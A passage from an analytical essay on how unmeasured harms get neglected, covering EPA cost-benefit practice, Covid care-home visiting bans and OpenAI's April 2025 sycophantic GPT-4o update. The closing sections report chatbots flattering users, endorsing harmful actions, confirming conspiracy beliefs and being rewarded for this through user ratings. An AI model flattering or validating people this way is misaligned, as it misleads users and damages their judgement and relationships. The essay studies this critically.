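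*Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court case, shows how unquantified benefits can be ignored. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to limit mercury from power plants, at a cost of $9.6 billion a year. The only mercury-related benefit it priced was avoided harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant, which came to about $5 million. The agency also believed that mercury caused memory loss, developmental delays and behavioural problems, but it did not put a monetary value on them. The Court ruled by five votes to four that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". His comparison, a ratio of about 1,920 to 1, left out the harms the agency had not priced.

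Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, drew the opposite lesson from cases like this. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), he argued that agencies should put a monetary value on more benefits, because some that once seemed unquantifiable were later quantified. This would work for much of the harm from mercury, since researchers can measure memory loss and estimate how much of it a given exposure causes. The EPA's analysis was therefore incomplete partly because research was missing. Dignity is harder to value this way because willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Prisoners have very little, so an estimate based on what they would pay would partly reflect their poverty.

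Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, recommends break-even analysis for such cases. He was defending his own work, since he ran the White House's regulatory review office when Obama signed the order on dignity and when the department issued the prison and disability rules. Sunstein (2024) suggests that agencies can sometimes make the method more disciplined by setting an upper or lower bound on the missing benefit, or by comparing it with something that already has a dollar value, such as a small reduction in the risk of death.

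Break-even analysis works best when the unquantified benefits clearly exceed the threshold or clearly fall short of it. A threshold of five cents a visit is an easy case. For mercury, the missing benefits would have had to be worth nearly $9.6 billion a year, or about $30 for each person in the United States. That amount is not obviously too high or too low, so the method would only have shown how much was in doubt. An agency can also call the same threshold reasonable or speculative, depending on whether it wants to regulate.

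Rachel Bayefsky proposed a third approach in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014). She doubted that agencies should put a price on dignity, and wanted them to describe specifically whose dignity a rule affects and how. The passage on toilets does this well because it describes what the wheelchair user has to do and who has to help. The prison assessment is vaguer and refers to paramount values and the country's deepest commitments.

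Her approach also has a gap, because a good description doesn't settle how much to spend, and an agency with a fixed budget has to compare a toilet room with a ramp. But it can be combined with Sunstein's, as in the 2010 rule. Readers of the rule have to decide whether the benefit is worth at least 5 cents, and they can base that decision on the account of a side transfer.

### Fine particles and ozone

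In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the monetary benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, fine particles (PM2.5) and ground-level ozone, after doing so for decades. Fine particles are no more than 2.5 micrometres wide, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Ground-level ozone forms when other pollutants react in the air. *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (Jacobo, 2026) explains that the agency used to put a dollar value on the premature deaths and illnesses, such as asthma attacks, that a rule would prevent.

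The method multiplies several estimates. Suppose a rule cleans the air in a region of one million people, and studies suggest that this lowers each person's risk of dying in a given year by 1 in 100,000. The rule prevents about 10 deaths a year. At $10 million for each death avoided, the benefit is $100 million a year. The least certain estimate is the effect on risk, especially where the air is already fairly clean.

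The EPA relied on this uncertainty. It announced the change in a routine revision of the limits on emissions from gas turbines, published on 15 January. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency argued that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency also said that its estimates had become more uncertain as emissions fell. The Republic, a newspaper, reported that the agency promised to keep reporting emissions in physical units and to return to dollar values once it trusted its models enough. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email that extends the change to every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

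Business groups had long complained about the old practice. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, said the change could answer their criticism that the government gave fine particles too much weight in rules on other pollutants, such as mercury and lead (Bracewell, 2026). For the mercury rule, the EPA put total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year in a second analysis, on which it did not base its decision to regulate. Nearly all of this came from removing fine particles, which the same equipment would capture. The complaint gives no reason to leave avoided deaths out of the analysis, because people who avoid a fatal heart attack benefit whichever pollutant the rule names. It does raise a fair question about which law to use, since the agency could regulate particles directly.

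Economists and health researchers dispute the agency's reasoning too. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) describes the new position as an attack on peer-reviewed methods the agency had used for decades. Bloomberg Government's *Muting Health Costs in Air Rules Eases Deregulation* (2026) adds that the public had used the figures to hold the government to account.

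The agency's argument resembles Yankelovich's warning about arbitrary numbers, but an uncertain number isn't necessarily arbitrary. In the example above, the benefit would be $50 million if the true effect on risk were half as large, and $200 million if it were twice as large. That range is wide, but all of it is well above zero, and the agency could have published it.

The EPA complained that its past estimates lacked ranges, but a news report, *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, cites the agency's 2024 analysis of turbine standards, which put these benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. If that range was too narrow, the EPA should have widened it. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which Trump had just reinstated, agencies are supposed to analyse uncertainty formally when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion. Forecasts of what companies will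 spend on pollution controls are also uncertain, but the EPA kept estimating those costs in dollars.

The EPA did not claim that the deaths were unimportant or imaginary, so the third and fourth steps of the fallacy don't apply to what it published. Its motives are harder to judge. An administration that wants to repeal regulations gains from leaving one of their benefits out of the dollar comparison, which is reason to be suspicious but does not prove that the uncertainty was a pretext. Whatever the motive, the omission can affect decisions, because the new analyses give costs in dollars but for health give only tons of pollution, which are hard to compare with dollars. The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that people give less weight to whichever side is harder to compare.

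A court reviewing a rule that relies on the new practice would mostly ask whether the agency had explained its reasons. Under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox*, an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it, but it must explain more fully when it contradicts its earlier factual findings. The EPA openly acknowledged the change. Its opponents' best argument would be that uncertainty about the size of a benefit is a poor reason not to put a figure on it.

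The EPA could also have used break-even analysis, as the Justice Department did when it couldn't predict how many assaults its standards would prevent. If repealing a limit would save companies $100 million a year, and each death avoided is valued at $10 million, the repeal is justified only if it causes fewer than 10 extra deaths a year, leaving illness aside. The agency would need to say whether it believed the number was below 10 and give its evidence, but it would not need a precise estimate.

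## Care-home visiting bans during the Covid-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, many governments stopped families from visiting relatives in care homes. Governments published the number of new Covid-19 infections and deaths every day, but nobody published a figure for what residents lost because of the bans. In England, even the death count was incomplete, because until 29 April the government's daily toll covered only people who had died in hospital. *Closing Submissions from the Disabled Peoples Organisations* (2025) attributes this to the low status of social care, and argues that planning and data collection concentrated on health at first.

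### The rules in England and the United States

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, set the rules in the United States. In England the Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance, which managers had to apply to their own homes.

| Date | Country | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2020 | US | No visitors, except case by case, as when a resident is dying |
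| 2 April 2020 | England | No family or friends, except next of kin in exceptional situations such as the end of life |
| 22 July 2020 | England | Managers decide, with advice from local public health directors |
| 17 September 2020 | US | Indoor visits if the home has had no new case for 14 days and no more than 10% of tests in the county are positive |
| 5 November 2020 | England | Visits outdoors, at windows or behind screens |
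| 1 December 2020 | England | Indoor visits for people who test negative |
| January 2021 | England | Close-contact indoor visits stop again, except near the end of life |
| 8 March 2021 | England | One named visitor, who may hold the resident's hand |
| 10 March 2021 | US | Indoor visits for nearly all residents, vaccinated or not |
| 12 November 2021 | US | Visits for all residents at all times |

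Visits did not always resume when the rules allowed them. In *Care home visiting restrictions caused ‘immense emotional harm’*, Pickover and Fox report that many British homes still restricted visiting at the end of 2020. An English manager who let in an infected visitor might face deaths, an inspection and a story in the local paper. If the manager kept everyone out, residents would become lonelier, but their loneliness appeared in no official figure. American field commanders in Vietnam had a similar reason to neglect villagers' goodwill.

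The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, could have changed this by checking on visits. The Relatives and Residents Association, a charity, wrote to the commission four times between May 2020 and August 2022. According to the commission's evidence (CQC, 2025), the charity accused it of failing to actively monitor whether homes followed the visiting guidance.

### What officials knew in March 2020

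One of the first known American outbreaks was at a nursing home in Kirkland, near Seattle. By 18 March 2020 investigators had linked 167 infections to it, in 101 residents, 50 staff and 16 visitors. About a third of the infected residents had died. Homes had few tests and little protective equipment, and there was no vaccine. Since people without symptoms could carry the virus, managers couldn't tell which visitors were safe.

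In their memo of 13 March, American officials told homes to offer residents phone and video calls with relatives, and both countries made an exception to their bans for dying residents. But neither the memo nor the English guidance of 2 April included an estimate of how much harm separation would do, or how that harm would grow if a ban meant to last weeks lasted months. The officials treated visits as something that calls could mostly replace until a resident was about to die.

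An English court decided *BP v Surrey County Council* on 25 March 2020. A care home had suspended visits to an 83-year-old man who was deaf and had Alzheimer's disease, and his daughter objected. The judge explicitly weighed the ban's interference with the man's rights against the threat to life, and held that the threat justified the ban.

Officials have since described their decisions in similar terms. A senior nursing official in Northern Ireland told the public inquiry into the pandemic that visiting meant "balancing the risk of infection" against the potential harm of isolation (BBC, *Care homes visits during Covid about managing risk, inquiry hears*). The UK Health Security Agency (2025), which took over the work of Public Health England, told the inquiry that officials should weigh benefits against harms when writing guidance. Both organisations were defending their record years later,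 and the second statement describes how officials should write guidance, not how they wrote it during the pandemic. John's Campaign and Care Rights UK (2024), two groups that speak for people in care and their families, argue that decision makers failed to inquire into the indirect harm of the restrictions.

The campaigners have some independent support. Professor Stephen Barclay, an expert witness at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), wrote in his report that the early focus was on infection control, intensive care and emergency care, but not palliative care, even though officials expected tens of thousands of extra deaths. Palliative care aims to keep people comfortable at the end of life, so leaving it out of the plans made it less likely that anyone would organise visits to the dying.

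### The harm to residents and families

Some of the harm could be measured, because American nursing homes regularly assess every resident's mood, weight, continence and thinking for the federal government. Michael Levere, Patricia Rowan and Andrea Wysocki used these records for 29,097 residents of Connecticut nursing homes in *The Adverse Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Nursing Home Resident Well-Being* (2021). In the months after early March 2020, the share of residents with symptoms of depression rose by 6 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The share with large unplanned weight loss also rose by 6 points, to two and a half times its earlier level.

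Covid-19 causes weight loss, but the researchers also found a rise in weight loss among residents who never had the disease. In a typical week about 7.5 per cent of them had lost a lot of weight, compared with about 4 per cent of all residents before the pandemic. Relatives often help residents to eat, so the visiting ban is a plausible cause. But homes also closed their dining rooms and ran short of staff, and the records don't show how much each of these contributed.

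Some researchers used surveys to ask people more directly, but they had no measurements from before the ban. Henriëtte van der Roest and colleagues questioned 193 Dutch residents without severe cognitive impairment, 1,609 relatives and 811 staff in 2020, six to ten weeks after the Netherlands closed its homes to visitors. They found high levels of loneliness and depression, and staff reported that residents' mood and behaviour had worsened. Residents with severe dementia, who were least able to understand why visits had stopped, could not answer the survey themselves.

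Interviews give a better idea of what the bans took from residents, which included some autonomy as well as company. *The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents*, a review, covers eight interview-based studies of the first lockdown. Residents in Israel mostly understood the reasons for the rules but felt they had lost control over their own lives, and residents in another study also described a loss of self-determination.

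*Psychosocial Impact of COVID-19 Nursing Home Restrictions on Visitors of Residents*, a 2020 Irish survey with 225 responses, found low wellbeing among many visitors, and even lower wellbeing among those whose relative had cognitive impairment. It surveyed people only once, so it can't show that the restrictions caused the low wellbeing, and the researchers call the study hypothesis-generating.

The best figures on dying alone come from Sweden, which also banned visits to care homes. Peter Strang and colleagues (2020) used a national register to study 1,346 people who died of Covid-19 in nursing homes and hospitals. Someone was with 59 per cent of them when they died, compared with 83 per cent of a group who had died the year before. The person present could have been a nurse, so the figures don't show how many died without their family.

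In Britain most of the evidence is testimony. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) announced that it had collected personal stories from the public and added 336 interviews and 38 events for its record on social care. People who were badly hurt are more likely to come forward, so the stories show what the rules could mean but not how common an experience was. One woman had not touched her mother for ten months when her mother became gravely ill. Pickover and Fox report that the care home let the daughter stand outside the patio door in the rain and snow for the last few days.

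Some of the harm from isolation may even be hidden in the death counts. In an opinion piece, *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot*, Paton (2026) points out that care-home deaths from causes other than Covid-19 also peaked in April and May 2020. He accepts that doctors may have missed the virus in some of these people, and the timing suggests that they did, because these deaths peaked as the virus spread. Isolation should have done more damage the longer it lasted, yet care-home deaths returned to roughly normal levels that summer while many homes were still closed to visitors. This doesn't rule out deaths from isolation, since the frailest residents had already died by then.

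### Twenty-six Dutch nursing homes

The Netherlands closed its nursing homes to visitors on 20 March 2020. On 11 May it let 26 of them reopen, to find out whether families could return without causing new outbreaks. Local health authorities chose homes around the country that were free of the virus. According to *Involve Residents to Ensure Person-Centered Nursing Home Care During Crises*, each resident could at first have only one designated visitor, who had to make an appointment and pass a health check. Some homes limited visits to between 30 and 60 minutes, and others set no limit.

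Researchers followed all 26 homes and studied five of them in depth. In *Allowing Visitors Back in the Nursing Home During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020), Hilde Verbeek and colleagues reported that the homes had complied well enough with their own rules and that none had reported a new infection. The government then allowed all Dutch nursing homes to cautiously reopen to visitors.

The absence of infections is limited evidence that the visits were safe. If each home had an 11 per cent chance of an outbreak during the trial, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 26 homes had one. The trial therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, which would mean about 110 outbreaks if a thousand homes reopened. The trial was also short and had no comparison group, and it took place in May, when the virus was receding in the Netherlands. The same visits might have been more dangerous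 in November.

Staff and relatives in the trial said that meeting in person was worth much more than video calls, especially for residents with dementia or hearing problems. This contradicted the assumption that a call was an adequate substitute. Families also said that masks, and having to meet outside the resident's own room, made visits less personal. Relatives needed a trial to find out what a masked visit was like, because a survey during the ban could only have asked them to imagine one. The researchers did not question residents directly and relied on other people's reports about them.

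This evidence didn't put a number on the value of a visit, and the Dutch government didn't need one. Once the known harm from visiting looked close to zero, it was enough to know that visits did some good. A small trial like this can inform a decision about something unmeasured if officials can stop it quickly, if harm would appear soon, and if someone records what people gain. Infections appear within about two weeks, so closing a home to visitors again could limit the damage. The trial's few weeks were too short to show whether visits slowed a resident's decline.

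A visiting ban is permanent for a resident who dies before it ends, though it may look like the cautious choice because officials can lift it once they have evidence. Waiting for that evidence therefore did more harm each week, and a trial of 26 homes was a way to shorten the wait.

The Dutch researchers continued to study visiting through the second wave, surveying 76 homes in May 2020, September 2020 and March 2021 (Gerritsen, Backhaus and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Visitation Guidelines During COVID-19 on Well-Being and Daily Life*). They concluded that safe visiting was possible and that a general ban was unnecessary and might do more harm than good. Because homes were not randomly assigned to stay closed, the survey can't show how many infections a ban would have prevented. In November 2020, six months after the Dutch trial, England piloted visits with rapid tests for visitors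 at about 20 homes.

### What a month without visits was worth

Break-even analysis, which US agencies use for benefits they can't price, can show how the case for a ban changed. Let *p* be the amount by which a month's ban lowers each resident's chance of dying, and *L* the number of months a resident would otherwise live. The ban then saves *pL* months of life per resident. If *d* is the share of a month's worth that residents lose when nobody visits, the ban is justified only if

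*pL* > *d*.

Suppose that in March 2020 an outbreak would infect half the residents of a home and kill a third of those infected, as at Kirkland, and that a ban would lower the chance of an outbreak that month by 10 percentage points. Then *p*, the reduction in each resident's risk of death, is about 1.7 percentage points. If residents would otherwise live for two years, the ban saves each of them an average of 0.4 months of life. It is justified unless visits account for more than 40 per cent of a month's value to them. Many people would have accepted a ban on those terms, although some residents would not.

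By February 2021 the National Health Service had offered a first dose of vaccine to residents of nearly every older people's home in England, and visitors could take rapid tests. Suppose that an outbreak would now kill 3 per cent of residents and that a ban would lower its probability by 2 points. The saving falls to 0.014 months of life per resident, or about ten hours, and the ban does more harm than good if visits account for more than 1.4 per cent of the value of a month. Apart from the Kirkland death rate, these inputs are invented, and a new variant could raise them. But the threshold falls so far that officials could see the balance had changed without putting a precise value on contact.

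The same reasoning supports the exception for dying residents, even in March 2020. If the risk is proportional to the number of visits, two days of visits to one resident would shorten the expected lives of everyone in the home by about 0.8 days in total. Most people would probably give up that much time to have their family with them when they die. So the homes that turned relatives away from a deathbed made a worse mistake than the officials who wrote the general rule, and the official guidance allowed those visits.

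The benefit of a visiting ban also depends on how else the virus could enter a home. Staff came and went every day, and a large survey of English homes in 2020 linked infections to agency workers and to a lack of sick pay. The UK inquiry found that some staff kept working with symptoms because they would not get full wages if they stayed at home, according to LBC's *Covid inquiry rejects claims of ‘protective ring’ around care homes*. Hospitals also discharged more than 35,000 people into care homes in March and April 2020, at first without testing those who had no symptoms. Paton cites research suggesting that these transfers caused only a small proportion of outbreaks. If staff were the main route, sick pay might have saved more lives than keeping families out, without harming anyone's relationships.

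The ban of March 2020 doesn't fit the McNamara fallacy well, because officials knew that contact mattered and had good reason to judge that it mattered less than a disease that was killing a third of infected residents. The fallacy fits better by the summer, when officials had daily infection figures but had made little effort to learn what months of separation were doing to residents. Nobody claimed that contact was unimportant or imaginary, so the error was Yankelovich's second step, disregarding what can't easily be measured.

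The American rules of September 2020 improved on earlier ones by widening the definition of compassionate visits to include visits to residents who had stopped eating without a relative's encouragement, or who were crying more often and seldom spoke. The new definition described the harm carefully in words. But for everyone else, indoor visits depended on whether the home had a recent case and on the share of tests in the county that were positive, so separation counted in the decision only once a resident had visibly deteriorated.

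### Families, courts and a right to visits

Families did more than anyone to get relationships considered in decisions about visiting. John's Campaign formed in 2014, after the novelist Nicci Gerrard's father, who had dementia, declined sharply during a hospital stay with few visits. In the autumn of 2020 its lawyers threatened to take the government to court, arguing that the law required homes to assess each resident individually and that the guidance encouraged blanket bans. On 1 November the National Care Forum, which represents not-for-profit providers, published an open letter asking the government not to shut visitors out during the second lockdown. In 2021 John's Campaign also challenged a rule that made residents isolate for 14 days after a trip outside, and the government relaxed it that May.

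Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights drafted a regulation in February 2021 that would have required an individual assessment before a home refused visits. The government did not adopt it. England had no legal duty to allow visits until April 2024, when Regulation 9A required care homes, hospitals and hospices to do so unless there were exceptional circumstances. Scotland has legislated for a similar right, known as Anne's Law. In November 2021, Texas voters amended the state constitution to let residents name an essential caregiver whom a home cannot keep out.

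Unlike break-even analysis, these laws do not require anyone to estimate *d* for each resident. They establish a right to visits, and anyone who wants to stop visits must justify doing so. This protects a benefit that is usually given less weight than measurable ones, but it could cause serious harm in a pandemic as lethal as that of March 2020, so the effect of each law depends on how people interpret its exceptions.

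The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* on 20 October 2026. It counted more than 43,000 care-home deaths involving Covid-19 between March 2020 and July 2022, according to LBC's *Care sector was 'afterthought' during pandemic as virus 'spread like wildfire'*, and found that governments had concentrated on protecting hospitals in the crucial early weeks. It called the first restrictions on visits "broadly appropriate in principle", but found that preventing visits had caused "incalculable harm", especially to people with dementia. Marsden (2026) reports in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* that the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, considered limits necessary at first but thought the balance of harms then shifted.

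Hallett recommended that governments prepare visiting guidance before the next pandemic, with the least restrictive measures possible and a right to in-person visitors except in the gravest circumstances. Such a rule may not be enough. A year after the visiting duty took effect, the government's *Review of Regulation 9A* found that the duty had helped some families challenge blanket bans, but that many people didn't know about it and monitoring was weak.

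## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, constantly gets feedback from users, who can rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, favourable ratings helped persuade the company to release a version that flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the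 previous version, which took about a day.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honest advice. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and preferred the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage. In it, OpenAI admitted that the model had gone beyond compliments to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

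### The checks before the launch

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check on a new version of the model.

1. **Offline evaluations.** Staff run the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. The April update did well on these, including the ones that tested its behaviour.
2. **Expert testing.** Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. They call these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers said that the April model felt slightly off.
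3. **Safety evaluations.** A model that fails these can't go out. They mostly cover what a malicious user could do with it, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to follow progress than to stop a launch.
4. **A/B tests.** A small share of users get the new version, and staff compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of everyone else. The users who tried the April model liked it.

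Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that staff called the winning version HH, and that people who tried it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. By then the product team had made the return rate one of its main measures of success.

None of the four checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. Its published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

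The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The newspaper's reporters, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test notes. But if the team did name the problem, the company ignored a much more specific warning than "slightly off".

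Managers then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as OpenAI put it. They launched it, and the company later called this the wrong decision.

There was a case for launching, since the testers were a small group with a vague complaint, while the trial users were the kind of people the product was for. But the trial could not have exposed this fault, because OpenAI recorded whether people liked the model and used it, and a flattering model does well on both. The Dutch trial of care-home visits was informative because it counted infections, so a bad result would have shown up within weeks.

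### How ratings entered the training

To make an update, engineers train a base model on examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the engineers' scoring system grades them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

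The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff reached a firmer conclusion, that the fault came from giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

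Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with an obvious flaw. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The candid reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at zero, any one change that raises it by 0.12 leaves the candid reply ahead, but three such changes raise it to 0.36, and training starts to favour flattery.

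Staff had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then looked for approval in the A/B test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it happened without any dishonesty. Users gave their real opinions, but because ratings were now part of the reward, a high rating was weaker evidence of a good reply.

### How far the fallacy went

Yankelovich's first two steps fit the episode well. OpenAI measured what it could, which was sensible, since a model that writes faulty code or helps criminals shouldn't be released. It then left out sycophancy, which was named in its own rules. Sycophancy was not hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

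The third step fits less well, because the managers discussed the testers' unease before overruling it, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had presumed that flattery was unimportant. They seem to have doubted the testers' reliability more than the importance of honest advice. The experiments on quantification fixation suggest one reason, since the good results were numbers and the testers' unease was not. The fourth step doesn't apply, because nobody claimed that sycophancy didn't exist.

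A company that doubts its testers can check how often they have been right. Before each launch, staff could note whether the testers felt uneasy, and later compare those notes with what went wrong. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the record would build up slowly. But even a few cases would have been more useful than assuming that a feeling is weak evidence.

### The remedy and what followed

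OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release and give direct feedback.

The new tests support the view that more measurement cures the fallacy, at least for faults already identified. They can't detect a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI conceded that its evaluations wouldn't catch everything. Its promise to act on qualitative concerns is meant for those cases, but outsiders can hardly check whether the company keeps it. There seems to be no public account of OpenAI since stopping a launch because testers disliked a model's manner.

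OpenAI's first correction was incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to its March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so for a second time it put measured gains ahead of the model's manner.

That version remained the default for months. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't be blamed for these cases, and they don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

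GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The reporters describe it as less validating. A team from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had also started to measure some of what it had missed before. It estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

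Some users disliked the new model and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The tests had improved, but the company was still under pressure to increase daily use, the measure that had helped to get HH released.

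### Advice about quarrels

A thumbs-up records one person's immediate reaction to a reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what flattering advice does to people besides pleasing them.

The researchers first compared 11 language models from seven developers with people. Across three sets of questions, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

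Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of them. Random guessing would produce about the same figure, so it doesn't prove on its own that models lean towards the user. However, the researchers say the result holds with other baselines. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

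In the experiments, participants either imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply, or discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering version or a critical one. The table gives the difference the flattering version made on a seven-point scale. The figures for quality and future use come from a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with the same title.

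| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated the replies as good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Flattery therefore improved the ratings a company might use to judge a chatbot, while making people less willing to repair a relationship. Labelling AI replies wouldn't solve this, because in a further experiment with 801 people, telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

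The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery. In the live chats, the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A neutral adviser would be a better comparison, because part of the gap in ratings may come from users' dislike of being scolded. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The study measured intentions after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

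Ratings also come from only one party to a quarrel, so they leave out the friend who doesn't get an apology. According to the preprint, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, so the user was less likely to consider the friend's side before rating the conversation.

### Ratings and the user's own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers people if it gives them false beliefs, replaces their value judgements with ones that aren't their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when a user asks Claude to script every message to a partner.

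They used software that kept the conversations private. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

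Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers then looked at cases where the harm seemed to have happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted against their values got much lower ratings than average. But ratings were above average where people had adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. Most of those people still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. Ratings can therefore help a company detect harm, but can be misleading when users don't recognise that they have been harmed.

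People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and a rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which also makes the model that did the grading, though they reported findings unfavorable to the company.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which predicts the replies people will favour and supplies a reward in training, would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answers. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so a reward can include approval without making them more common. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain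 why it favoured such replies less than the raw ratings did.

Frequent use doesn't show that users are doing well, either. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people talk to chatbots more, rather than because heavy use harms them.

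### Scoring respect for autonomy

A test might show whether a chatbot leaves people in charge of their own lives, if ratings can't. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting on the world. They broke this down into six behaviours and used a language model to help write 500 test messages for each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the replies of 25 models, starting from ten points and deducting for faults.

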